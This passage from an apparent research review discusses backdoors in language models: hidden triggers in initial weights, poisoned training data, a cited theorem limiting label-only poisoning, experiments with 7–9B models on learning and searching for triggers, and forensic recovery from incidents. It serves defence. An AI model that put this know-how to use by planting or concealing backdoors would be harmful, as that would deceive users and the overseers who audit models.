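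The starting weights of a new model are random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues hid their backdoors in these numbers in 2022. Committing to the numbers does not show that the trainer chose them fairly. They suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, or that several servers generate it together, in which case only one server needs to be honest. The training code also needs inspection, because an audit would reproduce any sabotage in it.

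The data is harder to judge. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful examples that were in the agreed dataset from the start. Publishing the dataset, as Donaghy and colleagues did, lets anyone search it, but a few poisoned examples may look harmless among millions of documents.

Verification still helps because it restricts the attacker to tampering with the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only choose the labels of training examples cannot install a backdoor with a cryptographically hidden trigger. For a language model, the label is in effect whether the example's reply is normal or malicious. To acquire the backdoor, the model has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the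 same rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new lists. The result also held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word patterns as triggers.

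This is encouraging, but the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko tested whether a defender could find them by running an existing search method on backdoored models. Each trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to appear. With one or two phrases, the search worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. The search was also given the malicious reply to look for, which a real defender often would not have.

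The theorem does not cover training texts that an attacker has optimised against a secret key. Verified training would not stop an attacker from supplying such texts, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used them to hide a trigger cryptographically.

Behavioural tests can supply some of the missing examples. Red teams, who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes find a trigger, but Jin and colleagues note that these teams test only for known kinds of threat. The sensitive test inputs of He and colleagues don't help here, because using them requires answers from a clean original. If these tests find none, the first examples may come from an incident. If the host has kept the prompts and replies, investigators can collect the triggering inputs, compare them with ordinary ones and try to reconstruct the rule.
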